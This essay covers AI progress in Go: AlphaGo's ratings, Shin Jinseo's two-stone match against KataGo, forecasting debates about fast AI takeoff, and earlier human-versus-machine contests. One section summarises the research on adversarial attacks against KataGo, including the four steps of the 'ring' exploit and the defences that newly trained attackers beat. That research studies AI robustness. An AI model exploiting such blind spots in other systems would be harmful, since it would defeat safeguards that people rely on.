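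Silver also said at Wuzhen that Master could give AlphaGo Lee a three-stone handicap, the same handicap AlphaGo Lee could give AlphaGo Fan. A chart of the ratings appeared on the forum Life in 19x19 the same week, and pookpooi estimated from it, in *DeepMind reveals latest AlphaGo's shocking strength graph*, that a stone was worth about 366 rating points at that level.

The exact ratings work out to 373 rating points per stone for the step from AlphaGo Lee to Master, compared with 198 from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Lee. A stone is worth more points among stronger players, which could explain some of the difference. Inflated ratings at the top of the scale could explain the rest.

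If Master's three-stone advantage over AlphaGo Lee also applied to people, Master would have been more than three stones stronger than Ke, because AlphaGo Lee's rating was already slightly higher than his. Silver's warning about handicaps between programs also applied to this inference, and Chinese news sites reported DeepMind's explanation that Master had no such advantage over top human players. AlphaGo Lee probably wasted part of its three-stone start by playing slackly when ahead, and Master had also trained on its predecessors' games, which exposed it to the kind of mistakes they made.

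At 300 points a stone, a lead of 370 to 1,224 points over Ke equals one to four stones. A handicap match could have narrowed this range. Krama, a forum member, asked why AlphaGo had not given Ke two stones after he lost the first game, and pookpooi proposed a ten-game match against Iyama in which the loser of each game would receive an extra stone in the next. DeepMind never arranged such a match, so evidence of how many stones the best human needs had to come from other programs.

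## The best human players and the programs, 2018 to 2026

After 2017, professionals could find stronger opponents without DeepMind. By January 2019 HanDol, a program from the South Korean game publisher NHN Entertainment, had beaten five professionals in a series of matches. The fifth was Shin Jinseo, then 18, who told reporters that "there was a big difference in judgment" and that his generation would find it hard to win even if they worked hard, according to Aju News.

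Lee Sedol, who retired that November, played a farewell match against HanDol in December. He won the first game with a two-stone handicap, lost the second without one, and lost the third with two stones again. In 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that he had learned Go as an art, and that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art" (quoted in towforce, 2026, *Article*, a post on TalkChess).

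### Finding the handicap that makes a game fair

When one side wins every even game, a useful measure of the gap is the head start the other side needs to win half the time. Komi measures this more finely than handicap stones do. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told Lantz in *go lives* that he practices against a program by taking Black and giving himself 35 extra points. A professional needs a much smaller head start.

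Before 2026 most of the evidence about how professionals do against programs came from casual games. FineArt, a program by the Chinese company Tencent, plays on the server FoxGo and gives any professional a two-stone handicap. Morse puts its win rate at about 90%, a little lower against the very best. But each side has only one minute a move, and the professionals have little reason to try their hardest. *Beyond AlphaGo, Can AI Earn Trust Even in Human Context?* (PR Newswire, April 2026) announced a more formal test in Seoul, seven handicap games between a program and seven professionals. The best-known test came three months later, when Shin played KataGo.

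### KataGo and the conditions in Seoul

KataGo is a free, open-source program by David Wu, who posts online as lightvector. Volunteers donate the computing power for its training. Like AlphaGo Zero, it learns by self-play and combines a neural network with a search. It also estimates the final score and, unlike AlphaGo, favors moves that win by more points. Players can use it to see how many points a move loses, so it has become a popular teaching tool.

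Shin had held first place in the world rankings for several years. Star News Korea (2026) reported that Wang Xinghao, ranked fourth in China, knocked him out in the semifinals of the LG Cup and won the title in June 2026. But Morse considers Shin the strongest human player in history and more dominant in Go than Magnus Carlsen is in chess.

The publisher of a mathematics workbook series and the newspaper Korea Economic Daily sponsored the match, a best-of-three with a two-stone handicap in every game. The newspaper column 정 (2026), in *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간 [세계바둑산책⑧]* explains that the stones acknowledged the program's superiority. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), the organizers meant the stones and the extra time to give both sides roughly equal chances.

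Shin had five hours, then overtime at 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute while Shin was thinking. It ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards, consumer hardware from 2020, according to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. Shin could resign only if he was at least 30 points behind or had lost a large group.

White's komi was only half a point. Two stones without normal komi are worth about one and a half free moves, which Morse puts at 18 to 18.5 points. Other reports of the match give 17 or 18.5.

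观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese report, gives Shin's winning chance at the start as 99%. A figure like that comes from a program and assumes that both sides play equally well from that position. Almost nobody expected Shin to win the match. The report cites Yonhap as saying that people in the Go world would have counted a single win as a success, and the newspaper Chosun Ilbo as saying that KataGo's earlier results when giving professionals two stones had been overwhelming.

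### The three games

| Game | Date | Moves | Result | Points Shin lost from a lead of 18.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | 245 | KataGo by resignation | More than 18.5 |
| 2 | 19 July | 290 or 299 | Shin by 4.5 | 14 |
| 3 | 21 July | 221 | Shin by 11.5 | 7 |

On move 3 of the first game, KataGo surprised Shin by approaching a corner from unusually far away. Shin said afterwards that his preparation had become useless within two moves and that he had wanted to ask for a restart. He had hoped to lead by about 13 points in the middle of the game, which he thought would be enough to reach the endgame safely.

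Shin played cautiously and avoided fights, but his lead shrank. On move 90 he made a slightly inaccurate push. To make up for it he had to kill a white group in the center, and Hong Minpyo, the head coach of the Korean national team, said on the broadcast that a win was now almost impossible. The group lived. Shin gambled, ended up with two large groups but could save only one, and resigned when the other died.

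In the second game Shin steered into the "flying knife", one of the longest and most complicated corner sequences in Go. It settles a large part of the board early and leaves the program less room to catch up. KataGo played moves that would be very hard for someone seeing them for the first time, but Shin had studied the sequence with KataGo and knew the answers. Morse compares it to playing tic-tac-toe against someone who doesn't know that people can memorize the game.

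Shin's lead came under threat when KataGo attacked in the middle game. For a while he thought he was losing, he said in 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), but he calmed down, found the right move and played the endgame without a mistake. He had hoped to win all three games, but after the first game he thought even one win would be difficult.

The third game had no big fight. Shin used an attack starting at move 80 to build a large area from the top of the board into the center. He then turned it into territory and counted the score repeatedly until the end. He received 250 million won, including his playing fees, and a Genesis G90 car.

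### What two wins with two stones show

If Shin's chance in each game had been 10%, like an ordinary professional's against FineArt, he would have won two or more of the three games only about one time in 36. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result implies a chance of at least 13.5%. Starting from no opinion, as in the calculation for the Lee Sedol match, the probability that Shin was the favorite with two stones is

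∫ 12p²(1 − p) dp from ½ to 1 = 11/16

or about 69%. So two stones were probably about the right handicap for this player against this version of KataGo, but three games can't say much more than that.

The version matters because KataGo was not at full strength. It could not use Shin's thinking time, and Morse says the organizers had turned down its handicap mode. KataGo learned that mode from games in which one copy searched more positions than the other, and the copy that searched more learned to play sharp, complicated moves that a weaker opponent would probably get wrong. In ordinary mode, KataGo plays as if its opponent were as strong as itself, so it tends not to set traps when it is 18 points behind. Morse at first took the odd third move of game one as a sign that the mode was on. He later called such a move "astoundingly unlikely" with the mode off, and nobody seems to have explained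 it.

Shin also had a better chance to prepare than Lee and Ke Jie, because DeepMind did not let them practice against AlphaGo. Anyone can download KataGo, and Shin had prepared his strategy for more than a month. People who played the programs of the 1990s often found ways to beat them. Shin prepared the flying knife in a similar way, though he was relying on his own memory more than on a flaw in the program.

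Morse argues that the third game does not show Shin to be close to KataGo in an even game. Shin lost only seven points in it, about the value of komi, which would suggest that he could keep a game close without handicap stones by playing Black without komi. But a player with a big lead can give up points to simplify the position, and Morse thinks Shin did so deliberately. In an even game he would have no points to spare, and KataGo would need to gain only a little to win.

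At roughly 300 Elo points a stone, a player who needs a two-stone handicap to be level with a program is about 600 points weaker, and would win about one even game in 33. Shin was more pessimistic, telling the Korea Economic Daily, "It is impossible to beat AI on even terms at this point," as quoted in Live in the Future's *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*.

That article argues that the gap depends on style, since Shin lost at least 18 points when he fought and far fewer when he played quietly. This fits Shin's own account that copying the program's moves had led him into heavy fighting and easy losses. But the evidence for it is fairly weak, because Shin's cautious play in the first game also went wrong, and the article notes that three games are too few.

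Morse gives a different explanation of where Shin falls short. He thinks Shin read out sequences of moves better than KataGo in all three games, though most people expect a computer to be better at calculation. In his view, KataGo was better at judging the resulting positions. Shin might see that one line leaves him nine points ahead and another eight, but not be able to tell which is which. Shin said the same about HanDol in 2019.

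The sponsors plan a match every year against the top-ranked player. Next time KataGo may be allowed to use its handicap mode and to compute during its opponent's turns. If Shin keeps winning, the sponsors could reduce his head start to a game without komi. Several such matches would measure the gap between the top player and the program much better than the first one did.

### How newspapers reported it

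Some headlines about Shin's win over KataGo left out the handicap stones. 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) called the result a "human victory" over an AI god of Go. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) began by calling Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. In an online discussion of one such article, a reader had assumed from the headline that the games were even, although the article mentioned the handicap (CobraCommander had quoted the sentence about the stones).

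Calling Shin the "first human to defeat KataGo" is wrong even if the two-stone handicap is mentioned, because amateurs had beaten it in 2023 without any handicap stones. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, more carefully called him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, "albeit" with two stones.

### What professionals learned from the programs

Researchers can measure whether humans have improved by using a strong program to evaluate old and new games. For each move, they compare the program's estimate of the position after its own top choice with its estimate after the move the human played. The smaller the average drop from the first estimate to the second, the better the play. Unlike ratings, this method puts games from 1960 and 2020 on the same scale, because the same program evaluates both.

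By this measure, the quality of professional play was flat from about 1950 and began to rise after AlphaGo, according to a summary by Rinesi. A 2023 PNAS paper by Shin and colleagues (a different Shin) credits programs with improving human decisions by making players try new moves. TuesdayBornWhale, a competitive Go player who studies with programs, disagrees in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025) and reads the paper's data as showing that programs have had very little effect on how well people play.

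Karlsson went further than the studies and wrote in an essay that within a few years the weakest professionals were better than the strongest had been before AI. A reader replied that Karlsson had misread a graph.

One reason to doubt the measured improvement is that professionals learn from KataGo, the program used to measure it. A professional who memorizes the openings KataGo rates highest will score better when KataGo evaluates the moves, even if those moves are no harder for a human opponent to answer. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* describes professionals training every day by reproducing the program's moves. Shin plays KataGo's first choice 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for professionals. So some of the improvement could be imitation. The two-stone match is a small piece of evidence that some of it is real, since Shin had to find his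 own moves in the middle of the second game.

In a lecture on 16 July 2026, the day before Shin's first game, Lee Sedol said that AI had widened the gap between the top players and the rest because the top players use it better (서울신문's *'알파고 대국' 10주년 맞은 이세돌* (2026)). Everyone can now learn from the same programs, though, and a player in Europe no longer has to move to Asia to get an expert opinion on a move. Morse has found that useful, but he also says that weaker players tend to copy the program's choice instead of asking why it is better.

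In September Lee called the difference between himself and Shin "heaven and earth", according to 장 (2026), in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다[AI월드 2026]*. Lee has not played professionally since 2019, so he is judging Shin's games, not results between them, but few people are better placed to do so.

### Amateurs who beat KataGo

Morse believes KataGo is within one stone, about 14 points, of perfect play, and perhaps within komi. His evidence is that neither side can gain more than a point or two when KataGo plays a copy of itself or another top program. But games between similar programs can't reveal a mistake they all make, and KataGo turned out to have a very large one.

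In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, from MIT, Berkeley and the Fund for Alignment Research, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It had unlimited access to KataGo's responses, while KataGo's network stayed fixed. The first method it found relied on the scoring rules. *Champion Model Is No Go* explains that the attacker led KataGo to treat the game as won and end it too early. The attacker's stray stones, which a human would have removed first, were still on the board in KataGo's area and spoiled its territory under those rules.

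The second method was more serious, because it wins under any rules:

1. The attacker makes a small living group and lets KataGo surround it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside.
4. KataGo keeps rating the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and the attacker captures the whole ring.

With this method the attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at settings far stronger than any human. It otherwise played Go poorly, and amateurs could beat it easily. So the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats every professional in even games, and professionals would beat the attacker, a circle that no list of ratings can represent.

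People can learn the ring attack. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur one level below the top amateur rank and a member of the research team, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without a computer's help during play. By the Elo formula, that score would put Pelrine 458 points above KataGo and far above Shin. Nobody believes Pelrine is that strong, and the formula fails badly when a player has found a specific weakness.

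KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. Morse says that the known attack no longer works and that it played no part in Shin's wins. Whether the weakness itself is gone is a separate question. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses:

- training KataGo on positions that people had built by hand to contain rings,
- repeating the contest in rounds, with a new attacker each time and then more training for the defender,
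- replacing KataGo's type of network with a transformer, which processes the board differently.

The defenses stopped some of the old attackers. The researchers then trained a new attacker against each defended program. These attackers won about nine games in ten against the first program and about eight in ten against each of the other two, mostly with new variations on the ring. The result against the third program also suggests that the flaw does not come from one particular network design.

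So Morse can be right that the famous attack fails against the KataGo of 2026, but this is weak evidence that a newly trained attacker would fail too. He expects that many other such patterns exist, most of them too complicated for people to recognize. He doesn't find them interesting, since more training would fix each one and hunting for them is "not really about Go".

### Average strength and worst-case strength

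Let w(x) be a program's chance of beating opponent x, and let q(x) be how often it meets that opponent. Its average strength is the sum of q(x) × w(x) over all opponents. Its worst-case strength is the smallest w(x) over all opponents.

If a program beats each of 1,000 ordinary opponents 99.9% of the time and one attacker 3% of the time, and plays them all equally often, its average win rate is 99.8%. The attacker lowers that average by only about 0.1 percentage points, even though the program's worst case is 3%. Ratings, tournaments and Master's 60 straight wins all measure something like the average against whichever opponents happen to play.

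The worst case is also harder to measure than the average. A few hundred games against varied opponents give a good estimate of the average. To measure the worst case, somebody has to find the opponent a player does worst against, and a failed search may only mean that they didn't look hard enough. Each new attacker can only lower the estimate. KataGo's worst case looked excellent until 2022 because nobody had trained a program to look for it.

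Shin's match falls between the two. He prepared for one opponent and used what he knew about it, as an attacker does, but he won by playing good Go. Morse thinks Shin could have tried a ring attack but that it "would have been lame", because anyone could do that and people wanted to see him play KataGo for real.

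## What the five months between the matches say about the pace of AI

By DeepMind's ratings, AlphaGo gained 595 Elo points in the five months between its two matches, nearly as many as the 607 that separated Fan Hui from Lee Sedol, a gap most professionals never close.

AlphaGo soon became a standard example in arguments about AI in general. If programs usually go from beating a strong human to beating the best one in a few months, people who wait for the first win before preparing will have very little time, whereas a gap of several years would give them plenty. AlphaGo's gap looks short, but that depends on where one starts counting and on how much of the gain came from bigger computers.

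### The argument that the human range is narrow

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. He posted his reading of the Seoul match on Facebook while AlphaGo was winning the third game, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, republished it as *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (2016). He calls human-level competence "a small and undistinguished region in possibility-space". His argument has roughly four steps:

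1. Possible levels of ability extend far below and far above human ones, and the distance from a competent person to the best person is a small part of the whole.
2. AI often improves in big jumps, when somebody has a new idea and applies it with the large amount of hardware that already exists.
3. A program that moves in big jumps is unlikely to land inside a small region.
4. So at almost any time an AI is either much worse or much better than the best people, and a first win over a strong human comes late.

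If AlphaGo improved steadily from a rating of 3144 on 9 October to 3739 on 9 March, it gained 3.9 points a day, passed Lee's rating around 12 January and passed Ke Jie's around 6 February. Yudkowsky wrote that the time when programs were about as good as the best humans "was a week in late January". The date was a good guess given that he had not seen these ratings, but a week is too short. If "about as good" means winning between 43% and 57% of games, it covers a range of 100 points, which AlphaGo took 26 days to cross.

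The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated in a 2021 online discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky that earlier Go programs had gained about 200 rating points a year. At that rate, a program would be about level with the best player for only six months, even without a sudden jump in strength. Going from Fan's level to Lee's would have taken three years, but AlphaGo beat Lee five months after beating Fan.

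Early in the first game, Yudkowsky tweeted that he would be most surprised if either player won by only three games to two. DeepMind had fixed the date in advance, and he thought AlphaGo was unlikely to have progressed to exactly Lee's level by then. The 4–1 score fits this, but the prediction was not hard to get right, since two equal players would produce a score of 4–1 or 5–0 in 38% of five-game matches.

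A qualification to the post, made after Lee won the fourth game, described AlphaGo as probably "superhuman with bugs" and suggested that people might be able to find and exploit a machine's flaws for longer than its writer had thought. In Go, that period was short for average strength, since Master won 60 straight games within ten months, and much longer for worst-case strength, since an amateur could still beat KataGo in 2023.

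### Thirty years from beginner to best

AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence for AI forecasting, measured how long programs took to go from beginner level to the level of the best humans. In Go this took more than 30 years, from some time before 1987 to 2017, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020).

The 2017 date relies on an inference. Three wins over Ke did not prove that AlphaGo was the better player, but AlphaGo Zero later beat the same version 89–11. If that version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke, then by the Elo formula AlphaGo Zero was the favorite against him. This assumes that strength is a single number, but the conclusion is safe. 2016 would also be a reasonable choice, and a difference of one year matters little over thirty.

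The answer changes enormously with the starting point.

| Starting level | When a program reached it | Time until AlphaGo beat Lee |
|---|---|---|
| First Go program | 1968 | 48 years |
| Beginner | Before 1987 | More than 29 years |
| Amateur 2 or 3 dan (MoGo) | August 2008 | 7½ years |
| Amateur 4 or 5 dan | 2012 | 4 years |
| Fan Hui | October 2015 or a little earlier | 5 months or a little more |

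The MoGo row uses Kim Myungwan's opinion of its strength, and the 2012 row uses Christiano's estimate.

The times in the lower rows are so short because progress sped up and the remaining distance was smaller. DeepMind rated GNU Go, a 5-kyu amateur by its rank on KGS, at 431. Ke's 3615 is 3,184 points higher, and the distance from Fan to Lee is only about a fifth of that. So the first step of Yudkowsky's argument is true of professionals but much less true of Go players as a whole. AlphaGo Zero's lead over Crazy Stone was 3,256 points, about the same as Ke's lead over a 5-kyu amateur, although ratings from games between programs probably exaggerate that lead.

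The time AI takes to cross the range of human skill varies as much in other tasks. AI Impacts (2020) gives more than 30 years from beginner to superhuman play in English draughts, and about 20 years from beginner to high professional level in the video game StarCraft. AI took only three years on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, but the human range there runs from an untrained person to a trained one and leaves out the kind of differences in skill that separate most Go players.

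There were also warnings before Fan's defeat. In 2012, four years before the Seoul match, Zen beat a 9 dan with four handicap stones. Anyone who watched only even games against professionals missed this.

### How much came from hardware, people and data

Miles Brundage, who was then studying how to forecast AI progress, published an analysis of the Fan match in February 2016. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, accepted that it was impressive but argued that people should be "at least slightly" less surprised:

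1. A result is evidence of faster progress only to the extent that it beats what the existing trend would have produced with the same resources.
2. AlphaGo had far more resources than earlier Go programs. Its team had 15 to 20 people, compared with one or two on Facebook's Go program, and it used more hardware and a large set of human games.
3. The trend was already turning upward. Facebook's program had gained two or three dan within months by using neural networks, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan on KGS in January 2016.
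4. So some of the apparent jump came from resources and some from a trend that was already under way.

The programs in computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* also ran on different hardware, from two-core laptops in November 2014 to 1,202 CPUs for AlphaGo eleven months later, so a trend line through their results reflects both better software and bigger computers.

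The table shows how much the jump depends on hardware. The last column is each program's lead over Crazy Stone divided by 200 points a year.

| Version | Hardware | Lead over Crazy Stone | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015, smallest | 48 CPUs, 1 GPU | 252 | 1.3 |
| October 2015, one machine | 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 961 | 4.8 |
| October 2015, match version | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 1,211 | 6.1 |
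| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs | 1,810 | 9.1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 4 TPUs | 3,256 | 16.3 |

Brundage is right that the smallest version of AlphaGo was not far ahead of its rivals, though it still won 81% of its games against Crazy Stone, despite having two seconds a move when Crazy Stone had five. Facebook's program used up to 64 GPUs but reached only 5 dan on KGS, while AlphaGo with eight GPUs was far stronger than Crazy Stone, a 6 dan.

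Hardware explains even less of the gain between the two matches. In DeepMind's tests, each doubling of GPUs beyond eight added about 54 points. At that rate, if the TPUs let AlphaGo search four times as much in March as in October, they added about 110 of the 595 points. Adding all 595 would have taken about 2,000 times as much search. Most of the gain must have come from better training and larger networks, which also used a lot of computing power before the match.

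Thinking time also helped. Brundage estimated its effect by extending the relationship between GPUs and rating to the equivalent of five minutes a move, and got about 3500, close to Lee's rating. At 54 points a doubling, going from two seconds to five minutes does add about 390 points to 3140. But in the first game in Seoul, AlphaGo made 93 moves in just under two hours, or about 77 seconds each. Going from two seconds to 77 adds 285 points, for a rating of 3425. That would give the October program a 37% chance of winning each game against Lee, compared with the 10% its published rating implied.

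Hardware explains less of AlphaGo's progress after the Seoul match. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 with a twelfth as many TPUs. DeepMind's 2017 paper also compared network designs by training them on the same games and running them with the same search. Switching to a residual network, an image-recognition design whose layers add small corrections to what earlier layers computed, added more than 600 rating points. Merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. The two gains add up to most of the 1,446 points between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero, and neither change required a bigger computer during play.

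In training, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, at 0.4 seconds a move. At 200 moves a game, that is more than 12 years of play, so about 1,500 machines had to run at once if each played one game at a time. No earlier Go project had computing power on this scale.

Brundage also doubted that the win surprised everyone. The Wired prediction of another decade came from Coulom, who built Crazy Stone. But about a year before DeepMind announced the Fan result, Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a form of two-player poker, told Brundage that superhuman Go was at most five years away. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in programs' strength and predicted that they would pass humans in four years, which was about a year too early. If he had made the prediction in 2014, he might have given a later date, since the trend had slowed by then.

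### Years ahead of schedule

The most detailed exchange about the trend took place in September 2021, when Christiano and Yudkowsky argued in an online chat about whether advanced AI would arrive gradually. Christiano thought AlphaGo was a smaller jump than Yudkowsky took it to be. His case went as follows:

1. From 1980 to 2015 Go programs improved by about one stone a year, or about 200 Elo points.
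2. In 2012 the best programs were amateur 4 or 5 dan. The version that beat Fan, about four years later, was four or five stones stronger, and extra computing power explains one of them.
3. The best humans were only another stone or two above that, so beating them was not far off the trend.
4. AlphaGo Zero was much further ahead. Its lead of about 3,200 points over the 2012 level is 16 years of progress in five years, so it arrived 11 years early.
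5. Hardware during play explains at least two of those years, and games between programs exaggerate ratings, which leaves something like seven to nine.

Christiano started the conversation with an estimate of five or six years and ended it with an overall best guess of ten. So he agreed that AlphaGo Zero was well ahead of the trend, but he disputed that beating Lee was.

Christiano took the trend from Grace (2013), *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, which found that improvements in the areas it studied mostly formed "a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years". The report came out before AlphaGo, so nobody could have chosen its measure to make AlphaGo look predictable. Yudkowsky had suspected that counting in stones had been chosen for that purpose. He called the climb from amateur 5 dan to professional 9 dan "a HELL of a leap" for four years, and doubted that the 2012 programs were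 really 5 dan under normal conditions. Christiano replied that he was using "stone" only as a name for a fixed number of Elo points, 230 in DeepMind's conversion.

The forecast still depends on whether progress is measured in stones or Elo points. In March 2015 the best programs needed about four stones against a 9 dan. At one stone a year, they would have caught up in 2019. Lee's lead over Crazy Stone was 1,586 Elo points, which would have taken until 2023 to close at 200 points a year. AlphaGo caught up in 2016, three years before the first date and seven before the second. The forecasts differ because a stone isn't worth a fixed number of Elo points.

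The starting date also matters. Crazy Stone, rated 1929, is the obvious candidate for Christiano's 2012 level, but DeepMind tested the 2015 version. Measured from 2015, AlphaGo Zero made 16 years of progress in two and was 14 years early before any deductions. Starting in 2012 includes the three slow years when programs fell behind the trend, which is reasonable if you think slow and fast years average out.

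The yearly rates show the change most simply.

| Period | Points gained | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before AlphaGo | – | About 200 |
| AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Lee (5 months) | 595 | About 1,400 |
| AlphaGo Lee to Master (9½ months) | 1,119 | About 1,400 |

Judging from only three ratings, AlphaGo's rate of improvement rose sevenfold and then held steady. Even if only half of the rating gain carried over to games against humans, the new rate was more than three times the old one. DeepMind's staff probably saw fairly steady progress, while everyone else saw a sudden jump in January 2016, because they could not see any of the progress before then.

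AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no comparable break in chess. Between 1984 and 2018, the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list was never suddenly more than ten years ahead of the trend. The largest jump was four years, in 2008. The list didn't include Deep Blue or AlphaZero, so it doesn't show how either would have changed the curve. Christiano explained the difference by arguing that hardly anyone had invested in Go, so a large company could move far ahead by trying hard, and that this is much rarer in fields where many people are already spending a lot of money.

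### From Go to AI in general

The exchange belongs to a longer debate between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist, about what Yudkowsky calls "foom", a very fast rise in which a single AI project overtakes the rest of the world. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that AlphaGo Zero was evidence for his side:

1. Hanson expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialized parts from many companies, and less on the basic design of a system.
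2. AlphaGo Zero threw away centuries of human Go knowledge, used one simple network, came from one laboratory and got stronger.
3. Go programs went from never beating a professional to being far beyond all of them in two years, and did so without any AI improving its own design.
4. If that much speed is possible without self-improvement, a general AI that can improve itself could be faster still.

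The facts about Go are mostly right. In its 2017 paper, DeepMind tested the value of human knowledge directly by training the same kind of network on human games, and the self-taught program beat that network after less than 24 hours of training. But training took only three days because DeepMind used so many machines, and the most valuable change to the network came from image recognition, the kind of sharing between groups that Hanson expects. Yudkowsky also admitted that he would not have predicted AlphaGo, so its speed was not a success for his forecasts.

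Hanson's reply was mainly about scope. A single product, such as a Go program or a washing machine, can improve suddenly when a small team has a good idea. An AI that could do most of the work in an economy would need competence in so many areas that it would resemble a nation more than a product, and nations improve steadily because no one invention matters that much. His reasoning, according to Open Philanthropy's 2016 notes on a conversation with him, was that the brain seems to consist of many different modules, and the more modules a system has, the less improving any one of them helps the whole. If a task passes through 20 modules that take equal time, making one of them ten times faster speeds up the task by less than 5%.

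AlphaGo had few parts, and removing any one of the three main ones lowered its rating by hundreds of points. One idea could therefore matter a great deal, so AlphaGo is weak evidence about systems with hundreds of parts. Hanson asked for a broad data set of software projects to show whether AI has more big jumps than other software. Such a data set would be better evidence than any single game.

Yudkowsky took AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui as a sign that neural networks were getting at something basic in human intelligence, because people learn Go by intuition. In the 2016 LessWrong discussion *How big a deal is this?*, a commenter objected that people could have made the same argument when programs mastered checkers and chess, or when Go programs first reached dan level, and that board games are a small part of what people do.

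Some of this debate has since moved to language models. Brundage had already distinguished general systems from narrow systems built with general methods, such as AlphaGo. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo later wrote that much of its description of AlphaGo Zero also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, the OpenAI language models of 2019 and 2020. They too used a simple standard design and a great deal of computing power, and did better than many specialized programs. That weakens Hanson's case, since one system now does many kinds of work. In 2017 he estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates, which looks far too slow given the progress of general models since then.

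General models may not cross the human range the way AlphaGo did. A general model has no single rating to compare with Lee's, because it can be far above the best people at one task and below a beginner at another. The time to cross the range for any one task is the width of that range divided by the speed of progress, and both vary. Go was unusually well suited to fast progress, because a program could generate its own training games and use the rules to determine exactly who had won.

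In 2021, Christiano said that measurements of AI systems usually improve smoothly, and Yudkowsky answered that the systems' usefulness may not. He gave the example of a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations but is worth almost nothing. AlphaGo fits both descriptions. Its rating rose at about the same rate before and after the Seoul match, but going by those ratings, its chance of beating Lee in a five-game match rose from about 1% in October to 93% in March.

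## Which human to beat: other contests between people and machines

AlphaGo went from beating a strong player to beating one of the best in five months. In other games this step has taken longer, failed at the first attempt or never happened. The table lists the main contests.

| Date | Game and program | Human side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 1992 | Checkers, Chinook | Marion Tinsley, world champion | Program lost 2–4, with 33 draws |
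| Aug 1994 | Checkers, Chinook | Tinsley | Six draws, then Tinsley fell ill |
| Feb 1996 | Chess, Deep Blue | Garry Kasparov, world champion | Program lost 2–4 |
| May 1997 | Chess, Deep Blue | Kasparov | Program won 3.5–2.5 |
| Nov–Dec 2016 | Poker, DeepStack | 33 professionals | Program clearly beat 10 of the 11 who finished |
| Jan 2017 | Poker, Libratus | Four leading specialists | Program won |
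| 2018 | Dota 2, OpenAI Five | Professionals | Program lost |
| Jan 2019 | StarCraft II, AlphaStar | Two professionals | Program won 10–1 |
| Apr 2019 | Dota 2, OpenAI Five | OG, world champions | Program won 2–0 |
| Oct 2019 | StarCraft II, AlphaStar | Ranked players online | Program above 99.8% of them |
| 2025 | Programming, OpenAI | AtCoder heuristic finalists | Program came second |
| 2026 | Programming, OpenAI | AtCoder finalists, two divisions | Program came first in both |

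### Checkers

Marion Tinsley lost only five games of checkers between 1950 and 1992. Jonathan Schaeffer's program Chinook came second to him in the 1990 US championship, which entitled it to challenge him for the world title. The American and English federations did not want a computer playing for a human title, so Tinsley resigned it and agreed to play Chinook anyway. The federations then created a separate man-machine championship. Tinsley won the 1992 match in London by four games to two, though one of his wins was a forfeit in a drawn position.

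After Tinsley resigned his title, it went to Derek Oldbury. In April 1994 Chinook played Oldbury and won three games, drew nine and lost none, a score that both sides kept secret until after the rematch with Tinsley. Beating the official world champion did not show that Chinook could beat the best human player, because Tinsley had given up the title without losing a match.

In the rematch, in Boston that August, Tinsley and Chinook drew six games before Tinsley withdrew through illness and the title passed to Chinook, according to the University of Alberta's *1994 Man vs. Machine World Championship*. Doctors diagnosed cancer a few days later, and he died the following April. The six draws are almost no evidence of who was better. About 85% of the games in 1992 had been draws, and at that rate two players would draw six in a row more than a third of the time.

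Chinook defended its title twice against Don Lafferty, probably the second-best human. In the first match each side won one game and 18 were drawn, and in the second Chinook won one game and drew 31. A rating list from about that time put it 80 points ahead of any other player, which implies a 61% score against the next best. Chinook was very likely the best checkers player by 1995, but it had never won a match against Tinsley, and nobody can now say whether the 1994 version was better than he was.

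### Chess

Kasparov was clearly the top human chess player in 1997. He was world champion, his rating of 2820 was the highest of his career, and he had just won a tournament at Linares, beating the players who finished second to sixth. He had also beaten Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, in a 1996 match. He lost the first game, studied the program's play, and won three of the next five. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997), the consensus afterwards was that he would have dominated even more if the match had gone on.

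For the rematch, IBM doubled the machine's speed to about 200 million positions a second and hired a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, to work on its chess knowledge full time. Kasparov won the first game, lost the second, drew three and lost the last in 19 moves after blundering in the opening.

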